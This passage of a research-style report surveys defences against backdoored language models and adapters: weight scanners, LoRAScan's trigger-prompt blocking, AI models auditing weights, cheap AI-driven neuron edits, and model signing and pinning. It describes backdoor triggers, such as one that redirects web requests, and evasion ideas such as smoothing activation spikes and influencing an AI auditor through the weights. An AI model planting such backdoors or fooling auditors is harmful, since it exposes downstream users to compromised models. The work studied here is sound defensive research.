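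On the Llama model, Lelle found four other measurements with an AUC of 1.000. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, with only three clean and three poisoned adapters, a measurement unrelated to poisoning has a one in ten chance of separating the groups perfectly in either direction. Among 19 such measurements, we would expect one or two to do so by luck.

Even on the same base model, a threshold can fail when the adapter's rank changes. Lelle's measurement separated clean from poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold from rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easy to fix, because a scanner can read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and use a separate threshold for each rank.

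The training recipe is harder to allow for, because a stranger's adapter may not come with an accurate description of it. Khilar tested the recipe's effect on complete fine-tuned models rather than adapters, using the method that measures how strongly a weight change responds to each token. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among one group of clean models. The method then flagged two of six other clean models, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Khilar had trained both at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

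Khilar fixed this by rescaling the change at each point in the network to the typical size for clean models before calculating the score. The method still caught every backdoored model in the same experiment, and none of the six clean models exceeded the threshold, though six are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the tokens, so it suits a method that looks for one unusual token. It would remove much of the evidence from a detector like Lelle's, which relies on the size of the changes.

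Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The base model affected the measurements more than poisoning did. Poisoned adapters differed from clean ones in a consistent way within each family, but the poisoned adapters from all three families did not cluster in one region, so the later version of their detector has separate settings for each base model.

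A scanner that needs separate settings for each base model has to be recalibrated whenever a new one comes out. If a hub needed 500 labelled adapters per base model, as in the February study, and each took ten minutes to train, the training would take about three and a half days on one graphics processor or under an hour on a hundred. A large hub could do that for popular models, but covering the datasets, ranks, learning rates and other training choices of unknown uploaders would be much harder. A general-purpose reviewer that needed no calibration would avoid this work, but a language model that reviewed adapters from their weights alone found none of the backdoored ones.

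### Combining a fast check with a slow one

Security companies have begun to work on adapters too. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a two-stage approach to detecting backdoored adapters before deployment.

Scanning in two stages can make bulk checks practical. Suppose a hub has 300,000 adapters, 30 of them poisoned. It starts with a weight check that catches 96% of the poisoned adapters and flags 2% of the clean ones, as in the February results. The check would flag about 29 poisoned adapters and 6,000 clean ones. Running a ten-minute behavioural test on only the flagged adapters would take about 1,000 processor-hours, compared with 50,000 for all of them. If that test caught 85% of the poisoned adapters and flagged 1% of the clean ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the weight check, the hub's staff would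 have to review about 85 adapters, 24 or 25 of them poisoned.

Using two stages lowers the detection rate to about 82%, because each stage misses some poisoned adapters. Lelle also combined the two kinds of check, but flagged an adapter if either one raised an alarm. This rule suits a company that has few adapters to check and can investigate every alarm. On the 1.5B model, the weight measurement caught every poisoned adapter that the behavioural test missed without RFC citations, but on the 7B model it added nothing.

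Both arrangements depend on the weight check working for the adapter's base model. If Lelle's 7B results are typical of larger models, a weight check that clears almost all clean adapters would also clear about half of the poisoned ones, which would then never reach the second stage.

### Blocking suspicious prompts while the adapter runs

A user may want an adapter that nobody can be sure is clean. Obidov and colleagues designed LoRAScan for this case in August 2026. It leaves the adapter in use and refuses individual prompts that seem to contain a trigger.

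LoRAScan monitors the output of the matrix *A*, which compresses the model's internal numbers for each token into *r* numbers. A trigger tends to produce a spike there at a few tokens. If *M* is the largest output for any token in the prompt and *ā* is the average, the score at one point in the network is

*s* = *M* × log(1 + *M*/*ā*)

The score is 1.4 if every token has an output of 2, but 16.1 if the average output is 2.5 and one token reaches 10. Before the adapter goes into use, LoRAScan calculates this score for 40 ordinary prompts and selects the 5% of points where the score varies least. It then refuses any new prompt whose average score across those points is unusually high compared with the original 40.

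Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters for five base models. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or add negative remarks. LoRAScan blocked 98.49% of 12,475 prompts with triggers and let through 96.59% of an equal number of clean prompts. The share of trigger prompts it blocked fell to 81% when it monitored every point instead of just the steady ones, and to 55% when it monitored a random 5% of points.

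LoRAScan avoids some of the transfer problem because it needs no labelled adapters and sets a new threshold for each adapter in about 12 seconds. But the thresholds, which were set using 40 ordinary prompts, did not transfer well to the test. Obidov and colleagues set them to refuse about 1 clean prompt in 1,000 if the scores followed a bell curve, and LoRAScan refused 1 in 29. Forty prompts are too few to show what the most unusual clean prompt in 1,000 looks like. Some of the selected points may also have seemed steady only by chance.

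If 1 prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, LoRAScan would refuse about 350 clean prompts for every one with a trigger. Wrongly refusing a prompt matters less than wrongly flagging a whole adapter, because the user can reword the prompt and nobody has to investigate. Still, a service with a million prompts a day would refuse about 34,000 clean ones. All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the test does not show how many prompts LoRAScan would refuse on a clean adapter, which is the usual case.

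The check adds about 30 milliseconds per prompt and can stop an attack even if every earlier scan missed the backdoor. It works only for someone who runs the model and keeps the adapter separate from it.

None of these adapter tests included an attacker who knew the detection method. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could smooth out the spikes by adding a penalty during training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread a backdoor over more links, though they expect that hiding the backdoor would also weaken it.

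The backdoors that Khilar trained to evade detection lost none of their strength, but they still left evidence in the weights. In all eight of these models, the trigger ranked first at one of the ten points that Khilar measured. The method missed it because it reported only the highest-scoring token across all ten points. Reporting the top token at each point would have revealed the trigger every time, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause on clean models.

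## AI models as auditors of other models' weights

Most adapter scanners return only a score and need recalibrating for each base model. A language model might also be able to read the evidence, explain in words what fine-tuning changed, and compare that with what the developer asked for. Three teams published tests of AI auditors in November 2026, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Other experiments show how cheaply a language model can do the tampering.

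### Reading raw numbers

In the hardest kind of test, the auditor gets only the weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, put the weights of two small language models into text files and told Astra that one model had poison in its training data. Astra could read the files but not run any code. The poison, of the kind Souly and colleagues had used, makes a model write gibberish after a trigger word.

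Astra chose the right model in all 10 runs when the poison was present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison in a short extra round of training at the end, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, a score that guessing would match or beat 17% of the time. It did better on adapters that gave a model a personality, picking the malicious one of a pair in 23 of 32 runs. But when one of the two adapters had a backdoor, it did no better than chance, with 13 of 32 runs right at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one. Astra never found a trigger in any of these tests.

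Even the 10 out of 10 is less impressive than it looks. Astra correctly identified the poisoned model because a few special tokens, which almost never occur in normal text, had changed only in that model. But it mistook these tokens for the trigger. They were probably traces of the gibberish, which the attack drew from the whole vocabulary. Poison that produced ordinary words would not have left this clue.

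Comparing a model with a clean version is also much easier than judging it alone, but companies rarely have a clean version to compare. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) describes an earlier pilot in which a language model could also run its own analysis code. The language model picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but flagged only 2 of the 17 when it saw them one at a time. It often found the changed output but would not call it a backdoor without finding the trigger.

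### A weight change on one page

Bulut's new method gives the auditor more help. Bulut calls the difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one an update. A fixed script condenses the update into a page of 80 rows, which the auditor gets along with six example tasks and a brief, a few sentences about what the update should change. The auditor then estimates the probability that the update does something relevant to security that the brief does not cover, and a probability above 50% counted as an alarm. The main auditor was Astra, which had no tools.

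The updates were versions of Google's small model Gemma 3 270M that wrote code for web requests. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial" changed the address in the code. For example, a request meant for billing.northwind.test would go to billing.northwind.invalid instead. Nobody can register either address, so the experiment was harmless, but a real attacker would use an address that collects the victim's data.

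On one backdoored update's page, the row that gives the backdoor away is about the token "test", which ends every address in the example tasks. The script produces it in five steps:

1. Take the list of numbers that represents "test" inside the model.
2. Feed it to the last feed-forward layer of the original model, and to the same layer of the update.
3. Subtract one output from the other.
4. Score the difference against each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary.
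5. List the five tokens with the highest scores, and count how many of 22 clean fine-tunes also have the first of them in their top five.

If *e* is the list of numbers for "test", *F*₀ and *F*₁ are the layer before and after fine-tuning, and *u*ᵥ is the list of numbers the model uses to score token *v* as a possible next word, then, apart from a rescaling step,

score(*v*) = *u*ᵥ · (*F*₁(*e*) − *F*₀(*e*))

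The top token was "invalid", 9 standard deviations above the vocabulary average. The next four were the same word with a capital letter, in capitals or with a space in front. None of the 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" at this point. Fine-tuning had pushed the update towards "invalid" where the original model was about to write "test".

The size of the change would not have revealed the backdoor. The page also shows how far each row departs from the clean fine-tunes, and this row scored 9.9. When Bulut compared the clean fine-tunes with one another, their most unusual rows scored between 5.8 and 14.2. To find the backdoor, the reader has to notice that "test" is the end of an address and that replacing it would send the request somewhere else.

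Whether the change is a problem depends on the brief. When the brief ruled out changes of address, Astra gave a 93% probability of a security change that the brief didn't cover. When the brief allowed requests to move to .invalid addresses, Astra described the same change but marked it as covered and gave a probability of 5%. The adapter scanners cannot make this distinction, because a planned move to a new address and a malicious redirect can change the weights in the same way.

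### What the reviewer caught

Astra flagged 40 of 47 updates with the main backdoor (85%) and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). The clean sample is large enough to put the true false positive rate below 4.1% with 95% confidence, a much tighter limit than most tests of weight scanners can give. If 1 update in 1,000 had this backdoor, about 1 alarm in 27 would be real, which a company could tolerate.

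Bulut also checked that Astra was using the evidence. Astra flagged none of the 47 updates after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 after Bulut instead deleted the same number of other rows.

Astra caught 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned, but only 11 of 16 when 4% were. Most of the updates it missed had the word "invalid" on the page, but in only one or two rows.

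The table compares Astra with a short script that reads the same page and looks for a new word where the model writes an address. The last column gives Astra's results with a different page, which lists changes in the models' outputs.

| Update | Astra, from weights | Script, from weights | Astra, from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backdoor: redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
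| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | – |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | – |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 | – |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | – |
| Main backdoor in a LoRA adapter | 0 of 48 | – | 41 of 48 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 26 of 320 | 1 of 160 |

Bulut designed the page around the main redirect, and the results get worse the less a backdoor resembles it. The page can show that one whole word has replaced another at a point the script examines, but it usually has no row showing a change of one character. This gap is serious because fake web addresses often differ from real ones by a single character. Bulut also asked another AI model, Gemini 4 Argon, to invent harmful changes. Only 16 updates learned them well enough to test, and Astra flagged 2 of those.

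The brief also made the task easier by specifying that the update should not change where requests go, which gave the auditor a specific change to look for. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model can write such a brief, but someone who downloads a stranger's model from a hub usually can't.

### Does the language model add anything?

The script and Astra caught the same number of main backdoors, but the script raised more false alarms. Bulut also compared them on a wider set of reviews, including some whose briefs allowed the redirect. Each one's score was the average of its share of correct alarms and its share of correct passes. Astra scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another program, trained on development models, caught the same 40 backdoors as Astra with no more false alarms, but only after Bulut used the test results to set its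 threshold.

So the page accounts for most of the performance. Astra's clearest advantage was that it needed no recalibration. When Bulut moved to a Gemma model with a billion weights, the script's old threshold flagged 17 of 27 clean updates. Astra, with the same instructions as before, flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the clean ones. However, an even simpler rule, which had been useless on the smaller model, made no mistakes on the larger one. Thirty-six updates are too few to settle which approach transfers better.

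The auditing model also has to be capable. Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as Astra on the same pages, but a smaller open-weight model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates.

The page of outputs is a stronger baseline than the script. Bulut makes it by running the original model and the update on the six example tasks, with their correct answers, and listing the tokens that the update makes at least twice as likely. Although the tasks don't contain the trigger, the backdoored updates usually made "invalid" more likely at the end of an address, but not likely enough for the model to write it.

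This comparison takes only twelve runs, six through each model. On full fine-tunes it found 46 backdoors and reading the weights found 40, a difference that could be chance. On adapters it found 41 of 48, while reading the weights found none. The most useful part of the page summarizing the weight changes covers a feed-forward layer that the adapters had not changed, so that part was empty. A different summary might do better, and CrowdStrike's adapter scanner also translates weight changes into tokens. Still, someone who has both models and a few typical tasks should compare outputs first. The backdoor changed the model's probabilities even without the trigger, which weakens the usual argument for reading weights, that testing misses the trigger.

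### Auditing a model without the original

A company that downloads a model may have neither a brief nor a trusted original. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, tested AI auditors in this position. The researchers, all at Microsoft, made 114 tampered checkpoints by editing a few neurons in three language models with 8 to 31 billion weights. They mixed these with 103 public checkpoints that they had not edited.

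Direct edits to a model's weights matter because Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on a model repeating poisoned training data, and an edited model may have none to repeat. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a simple version of that scanner's first step on one model trained on poisoned data and one edited directly. The first model repeated the attacker's phrase in 31 of 39 outputs, while the edited model never repeated it.

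Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours to audit each. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no clean copy and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The last column of the table also includes four audits that failed to finish.

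| Auditor | Checkpoints | Tampered | Clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (73%) | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56%) | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

The auditors found 73% of the edits without a clean copy. That is a strong result, especially compared with Astra, which failed to find backdoors in adapters when it could not run code. But all 114 checkpoints came from the same three models and had the same kind of edit, so the result is weak evidence of how the auditors would handle other backdoors.

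Two hours per model is too slow for a hub, so the researchers also built a quick detector with the help of AI agents. It takes five measurements of the model's last feed-forward layer, including how unusual its most extreme neuron is, and combines them into a probability that the model was edited. They fitted it on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of the 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones.

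Much of this performance depends on knowing how the attack works. An AI model suggested two of the five measurements, and the other three follow from how the edit works. A defender facing an unfamiliar kind of edit would not have those three. With only the two AI-suggested measurements, the detector still caught 32 of 35 edited models but raised 10 false alarms instead of 3.

The lower false positive rate, 9.7%, is still too high for a hub, because it would produce about 290,000 false alarms among three million models. The test included only 31 clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 23%. The detector would make more sense as a first filter, with an AI auditor examining the models it flags.

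### Tools that cannot clear a clean model

Astra's false positive rate in this test was under 1%, lower than almost any scanner's. But it never called a model clean, so a company that used only models Astra called clean would have rejected all 103 unedited ones. Under the same rule with Opus 5.5, the company would have accepted 96 of the unedited models, along with 47 of the 114 edited ones.

A company could instead accept every model that the auditor did not call tampered. It would then accept nearly all of the clean models with either auditor, but also 31 of the edited models with Astra or 50 with Opus. Astra is clearly the better auditor under this rule, although it gave almost no verdicts on clean models.

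The reason is that a missing verdict is also evidence. An auditor's answer changes the odds that a model is tampered with as follows:

new odds = old odds × (share of tampered models that get this answer) / (share of clean models that get it)

Getting no verdict from Astra is stronger evidence that a model is clean than getting a "clean" verdict from Opus, though most users would expect the opposite from the names of the answers. Astra gave no verdict on 27% of edited models and 99% of clean ones, so getting no verdict multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.27. Opus rated about 41% of edited models and 93% of clean ones "clean", so that verdict multiplies the odds by 0.44. If 1 model in 100 was tampered with, no verdict from Astra would lower the risk to about 1 in 360, and a "clean" verdict from Opus would lower it to about 1 in 225.

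Tanveer's own scanner, Neural Sentinel, has the same problem. It uses fixed rules rather than an AI auditor. The scanner feeds the model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, and checks whether any token makes the model write a request for an action such as starting a program. If one does, the scanner labels the model "backdoored". It labels a model with weaker signs "suspicious" and a model with no signs "clean".

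Tanveer ran the scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Clean models often react oddly to rare tokens because those tokens seldom appear in training data, so the scanner always found something odd. If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the scanner has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. If only "backdoored" counts, the rates are 80% and 0%. Both sets of rates make the scanner look better than it is, because Tanveer refined its rules on these same models.

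When the scanner does label a model "backdoored", it gives a reviewer something to check. For one altered Phi-4-mini model, it found the trigger token and the resulting request to open Notepad. The "suspicious" label is the problem because users will learn to ignore it, as JFrog says they did with Hugging Face's.

An auditor has good reason to hesitate, because one strange neuron can be enough to show tampering, but no search of limited length can rule it out. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors would escape any efficient test. Strictly speaking, "undetermined" is therefore the correct answer for almost every model. But companies still have to decide which models to use without proof of safety.

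Asking for a probability may work better than asking for a verdict. Bulut's instructions required a number from 0 to 100. Of 960 clean updates, including some that Bulut had designed to look suspicious, Astra scored 948 at 20 or less. When Bulut gave it no page, it answered 50 every time. Bulut's task was easier because Astra had a brief and an original to compare against, so the format may not be the only reason for these results. Even so, a probability lets whoever runs the auditor set the decision threshold according to how much damage a bad model could do.

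### Nine months from discovery to publication

In February 2026, Zeng and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the model found that editing a few neurons was enough to plant a backdoor. They published their account of this weakness in November.

The researchers say they first told security teams at Microsoft and other organisations. They spent the following months working out why the edit works, testing it on more models and more kinds of agent software, and developing ways to detect it. An early trial with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor was encouraging but flawed. It found all seven edited neurons in one model, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of them. In another session, it examined the clean version of the same model and mistook a normal feature for tampering.

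The account does not mention a scan of any hub for such edits. The good auditors, Astra and Opus 5.5, did not come out until September, seven months after the discovery. Until then, anyone who had found the same weakness with the same public tools could have exploited it, and users had no warning.

Publishing in February would have warned them, but it would also have told attackers about a method nobody could yet detect. JFrog's delay in publishing the PickleScan flaws gave users time to install a fix, but there is no equivalent fix for edited weights. The detector published in November misses some edits, and somebody has to run it on each model.

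### The price of tampering and the price of auditing

Planting a backdoor by editing weights used to require an expert to choose which weights to change and how. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash, an inexpensive language model, to do the whole job from a written description. Over 18 runs, the job took an average of 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in model fees, plus the use of one consumer graphics card.

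The backdoors made small models, with 0.8 to 3 billion weights, label positive reviews as negative when a certain symbol appeared. They worked 99.2% of the time on average, and the models' average score on seven multiple-choice tests changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Reversing a one-word answer is much simpler than making an agent steal passwords, so a backdoor more useful to an attacker might be harder to add without affecting test scores. In their main results, Liu and colleagues do not test whether a backdoor detector would have caught the edits.

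| Task | Time | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor (Liu and colleagues) | 16.5 minutes on average | Harder behaviours and larger models |
| Making Phi-2 write a fixed word (Tanveer) | 5.5 minutes | Attempts on other models that failed |
| Reviewing one page (Bulut) | 11.7 seconds, median | Preparing the page and the clean fine-tunes |
| Scanning with Neural Sentinel (Tanveer) | 7 to 146 seconds | Human review of every "suspicious" result |
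| Auditing one checkpoint (Zeng and colleagues) | Up to two hours | Human review of unclear cases |

Bulut's method needs 52 clean fine-tunes for each base model. Fine-tuning and checking each one took about a minute and a half on a desktop computer, so preparing all 52 would take about 80 minutes for this very small model. Each review then uses about 8,800 input and output tokens, so a company could review every update it receives at little cost. Egler and colleagues' agent, which also reads the training data, was similarly cheap.

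The comparison favours attackers on a public hub. An attacker pays only for the models they tamper with, and $1,000 would cover about 570 at Liu and colleagues' price. The hub has to audit more than three million models to find them. It has no brief for most of these and often no reliable record of the original, so it would have to use the slower kind of audit, which missed between a quarter and a half of Zeng and colleagues' edits.

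Attackers can also use any auditor available for rent to test their edited models before uploading them. If Opus 5.5 missed 44% of edited models at random, an attacker who made five versions and audited each one would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that passed. With Astra, the chance would be about 80%. Misses are probably not random, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

None of the three studies of AI auditors tested an adaptive attacker. The edited models in Zeng and colleagues' study were not designed to avoid detection. Bulut acknowledges that adaptive attackers were not tested, and describes another possible attack, also untested, that applies only to AI auditors. The supplier controls the weights, which determine the words the auditing model reads, so a supplier might be able to use those words to influence the verdict.

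Tanveer ran a limited test in which the attacker had to keep the edits small or spread out so that a comparison with the original weights would not reveal them. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact output the attacker wanted. This suggests that hiding an edit makes it harder to get the intended output, but a more patient attacker might succeed. The attempts were also designed to evade comparison with a clean original, which many defenders don't have.

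Defenders have an advantage that grows with time, because auditors improve while an uploaded file stays the same. Goworek and colleagues asked several generations of models to identify which simple video game a small network played, using only its weights. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that discovered the neuron edit, gave the same answer for 19 of 20 networks and was mostly guessing. Opus 5, released in July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. Naming a game is far easier than finding a backdoor, but the improvement took well under a year.

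A backdoor that passes every audit today may therefore fail one next year, and the attacker cannot test it against future auditors. A hub could re-audit its most popular models whenever a better auditor comes out. This would shorten the longest exposure windows but do little for users who download a model in its first few days.

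## Signing and pinning models instead of scanning them

Scanners and auditors try to detect anything harmful in a model. Checking a digital signature is easier and shows whether the files are exactly the ones a particular publisher released. Pinning is simpler still and keeps a user on one chosen version.

### How signing works

The main standard for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Google, NVIDIA, HiddenLayer and others developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature can cover a model's weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets together. Publishers can use their own keys, but Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing through Sigstore, a public service that replaces long-lived keys with temporary ones. The process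 has six steps:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It proves the publisher's identity to Sigstore, for instance through an email account, and receives a certificate that links this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
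4. It signs the manifest with the private half of the key and then discards that half.
5. It records the signature and certificate in a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and uploads proof of the entry with the model.
6. Before loading the model, the user's software hashes the files again and checks the hashes, the signature, the log entry and the publisher's identity.

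If *H* is the hash function and *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the files, the manifest and signature are

*M* = list of (pathᵢ, *H*(*f*ᵢ)), and *s* = sign(private key, *M*)

An attacker who changes one number in the weights changes that file's hash, so the hash no longer matches *M*. Changing *M* to fit would make *s* invalid, and the attacker can't produce a new *s* without the private key. The log protects against dishonest employees, because a company can watch it for unauthorized signatures in its name.

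A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since somebody with the stated identity signed them. It does not show whether that person is honest or whether the training data were clean. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned web pages would sign it in good faith.

Signing systems can also have flaws. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes one that let anyone with a single stolen login token keep signing as its owner indefinitely. The company reported it on 22 November 2026, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, though users still had to install them. Fixes for the three PickleScan flaws took 65 days.

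### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA signs the models in NGC, its catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated OMS. On Hugging Face, publishers can sign individual changes to a repository, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders could hardly check those signatures themselves, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, as *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) notes. Both findings are old, and the share of repositories with signed changes may have risen since.

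A signature is useless if nobody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, July 2026) found that checking OMS signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual job. KServe, a widely used system for running models on company servers, loaded whatever files the storage site returned. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check that stops a model from starting if its signature is wrong or missing. Blocking unsigned models matters because an attacker who can replace a file can usually delete the signature next to it.

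Computing time is no obstacle to signing or pinning a model. In Kliukovkin's test, downloading 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, took 37 minutes. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing them afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from disk again.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that this lets an attacker change a separate template or configuration file, and that signing the whole release is rare on open hubs.

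### Pinning a version

*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) explains that every model on Hugging Face is a Git repository. The site therefore keeps a history of changes and gives each change its own identifier. Users who request a model by name get the latest version unless they add a change's identifier, which gets them the files as they were after that change, even if the publisher has since updated the model.

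Anyone can pin a model today without the publisher's cooperation. Pinning also makes scanning more useful, because a scan of one version remains relevant for as long as the user keeps that version.

As Nesbitt argues in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), a pinned hash shows only that the files have not changed since the user chose them, and they may have been the wrong files from the start. Pinned users also miss security fixes until they choose a newer version. Signatures are vulnerable to what Kliukovkin calls a rollback attack, in which an attacker who controls the storage site replaces the current model with an older one from the same publisher, whose signature is still valid. Pinning prevents this, so the two methods work better together.

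### Three attacks

The table shows how the two methods would do against three kinds of attack.

| Attack | Signature check | Pinned version | Other checks that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file after release | Blocks it before loading | Blocks it for anyone who pinned the original | Comparison with an earlier copy |
| The publisher is the attacker | Passes it | Passes it | A scan or audit, or a list of approved publishers |
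| The publisher changes a harmless template days later | Passes it if the publisher signs again | Keeps earlier users on the old template | A review of every new version |

Signing works best against a swapped file. The signature check fails before the model loads, so a user who checks is never exposed and can warn the hub, but users who don't check are exposed until the hub acts.

This protection fails if the attacker controls the publisher's own release process. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes such an attack in December 2024 on Ultralytics, which makes software for detecting objects in images. The first malicious releases came out of the project's normal release system with valid signed records of their origin. The attacker uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, without such records. The records did not prevent the attack, but investigators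 used this difference to tell the two batches apart.

If the publisher is the attacker, a valid signature is easy to get. Mir2k could have signed its models with any email account, and pinning would only have preserved the malicious files. Users would still have depended on someone like Düzgün, who found the models four days after the first upload.

Signatures would help much more against attackers who impersonate a known company. If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter model and users' software had required OpenAI's signature, the software would have rejected the fake copy on the first download. The same applies to the imitations of Qwen. But the software has to check for a specific signer, since the attacker could have signed the fake under another name.

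Pinning immediately protects people who downloaded a model before its template changed, as Mir2k's did after upload. Anyone who first downloads the model after the change would pin the malicious version. It is safer to treat every new version as a new model and compare it with the last one, which would have exposed Mir2k's command. Hugging Face could probably make this comparison as quickly as it runs its malware scans, though harmless edits would still need review.

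### A signed original and an unsigned conversion

Most people who run language models at home use a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits than the developer's release, often about four instead of 16. Someone other than the developer has usually made this version, and the developer's signature for the original files doesn't match it.

The person who converted the model could sign the result, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who had added a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature. To verify a conversion, someone has to repeat it from the signed original and get exactly the same file.

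Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics that guide the rounding) were available for up to three quarters of them, but none recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings and processor type, and the GGUF format has no field for it.

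The environment matters because computers round differently. When calculating *a* × *b* + *c*, some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once. This tiny difference can change the scale the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

These gaps look fixable for new models. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one. After they added the rounding setting and the publisher's exact recipe for each tensor, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. A single compiler setting removed most of the differences between the computers they tested. In one test, this setting worsened the model's predictions by 0.06%, which could be chance. As of September 2026,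 it was not the default in llama.cpp, the program that makes these files.

The calibration data were harder to reproduce. When Liu and Tsai recalculated them for one model from the same text, none of the 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new values changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher would therefore have to release the original calibration file and include its hash in the signed manifest.

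If honest conversions can differ, an attacker can hide changes among the differences. In Liu and Tsai's tests, small random edits could pass as normal variation if they changed no more than about 0.2% of the weights, and a targeted edit escaped their statistical test entirely. They therefore want converters to sign a manifest of all their inputs, so that independent volunteers can repeat the conversion and publish the results in a public log. Debian, a version of Linux, took a decade to make more than 96% of its packages reproducible in this way.

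Even an exact match would not show that a model is safe, because the original weights could be malicious. Researchers have built models that behave normally until somebody quantizes them, and an honest person who repeated the conversion would reproduce the backdoor too.

### Should provenance replace detection?

To detect a poisoned model, a defender has to recognise an attack that may be new, whereas a signature check works the same way whatever the trigger is. The check also avoids the false alarms that make scanning a hub so expensive, because an unchanged file always has the same hash. It would almost never miss a changed file, since the chance that two different files share a 256-bit hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

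In *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, Verma and Patel of Trend Micro, which sells security software, want hubs to require signatures, standard records of each model's training data and ancestry, and permanent logs of every upload and change. They also recommend testing models for hidden behaviour.

The usual reply is that most models on a hub are fine-tunes, merges or conversions by little-known accounts, so knowing who signed one is little help in deciding whether to trust it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, only 29.6% named a base model, 7.1% declared their training data, and 7.7% had at least one "like". Requiring signatures would add a verified name to the 92.3% without likes, but users would have hardly any reputation to judge that name by.

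This objection is strong for the hub as a whole but weaker for the models people use most. The 198 popular repositories in Liu and Tsai's study came from only 61 publishers. A company could investigate 61 publishers much more easily than three million models, and accept signatures only from those it trusts. The company would still need to scan their models, because a trusted publisher can be hacked or unknowingly train on poisoned data.

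OpenSSF is working with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, to add training data sources and other facts to OMS signatures. The coalition set out its plans in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). With these records, users could look up which models had trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. But the publisher writes the record, and a signature shows only who made a statement, so a dishonest publisher could leave the dataset out.

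### What official guidance and the law require

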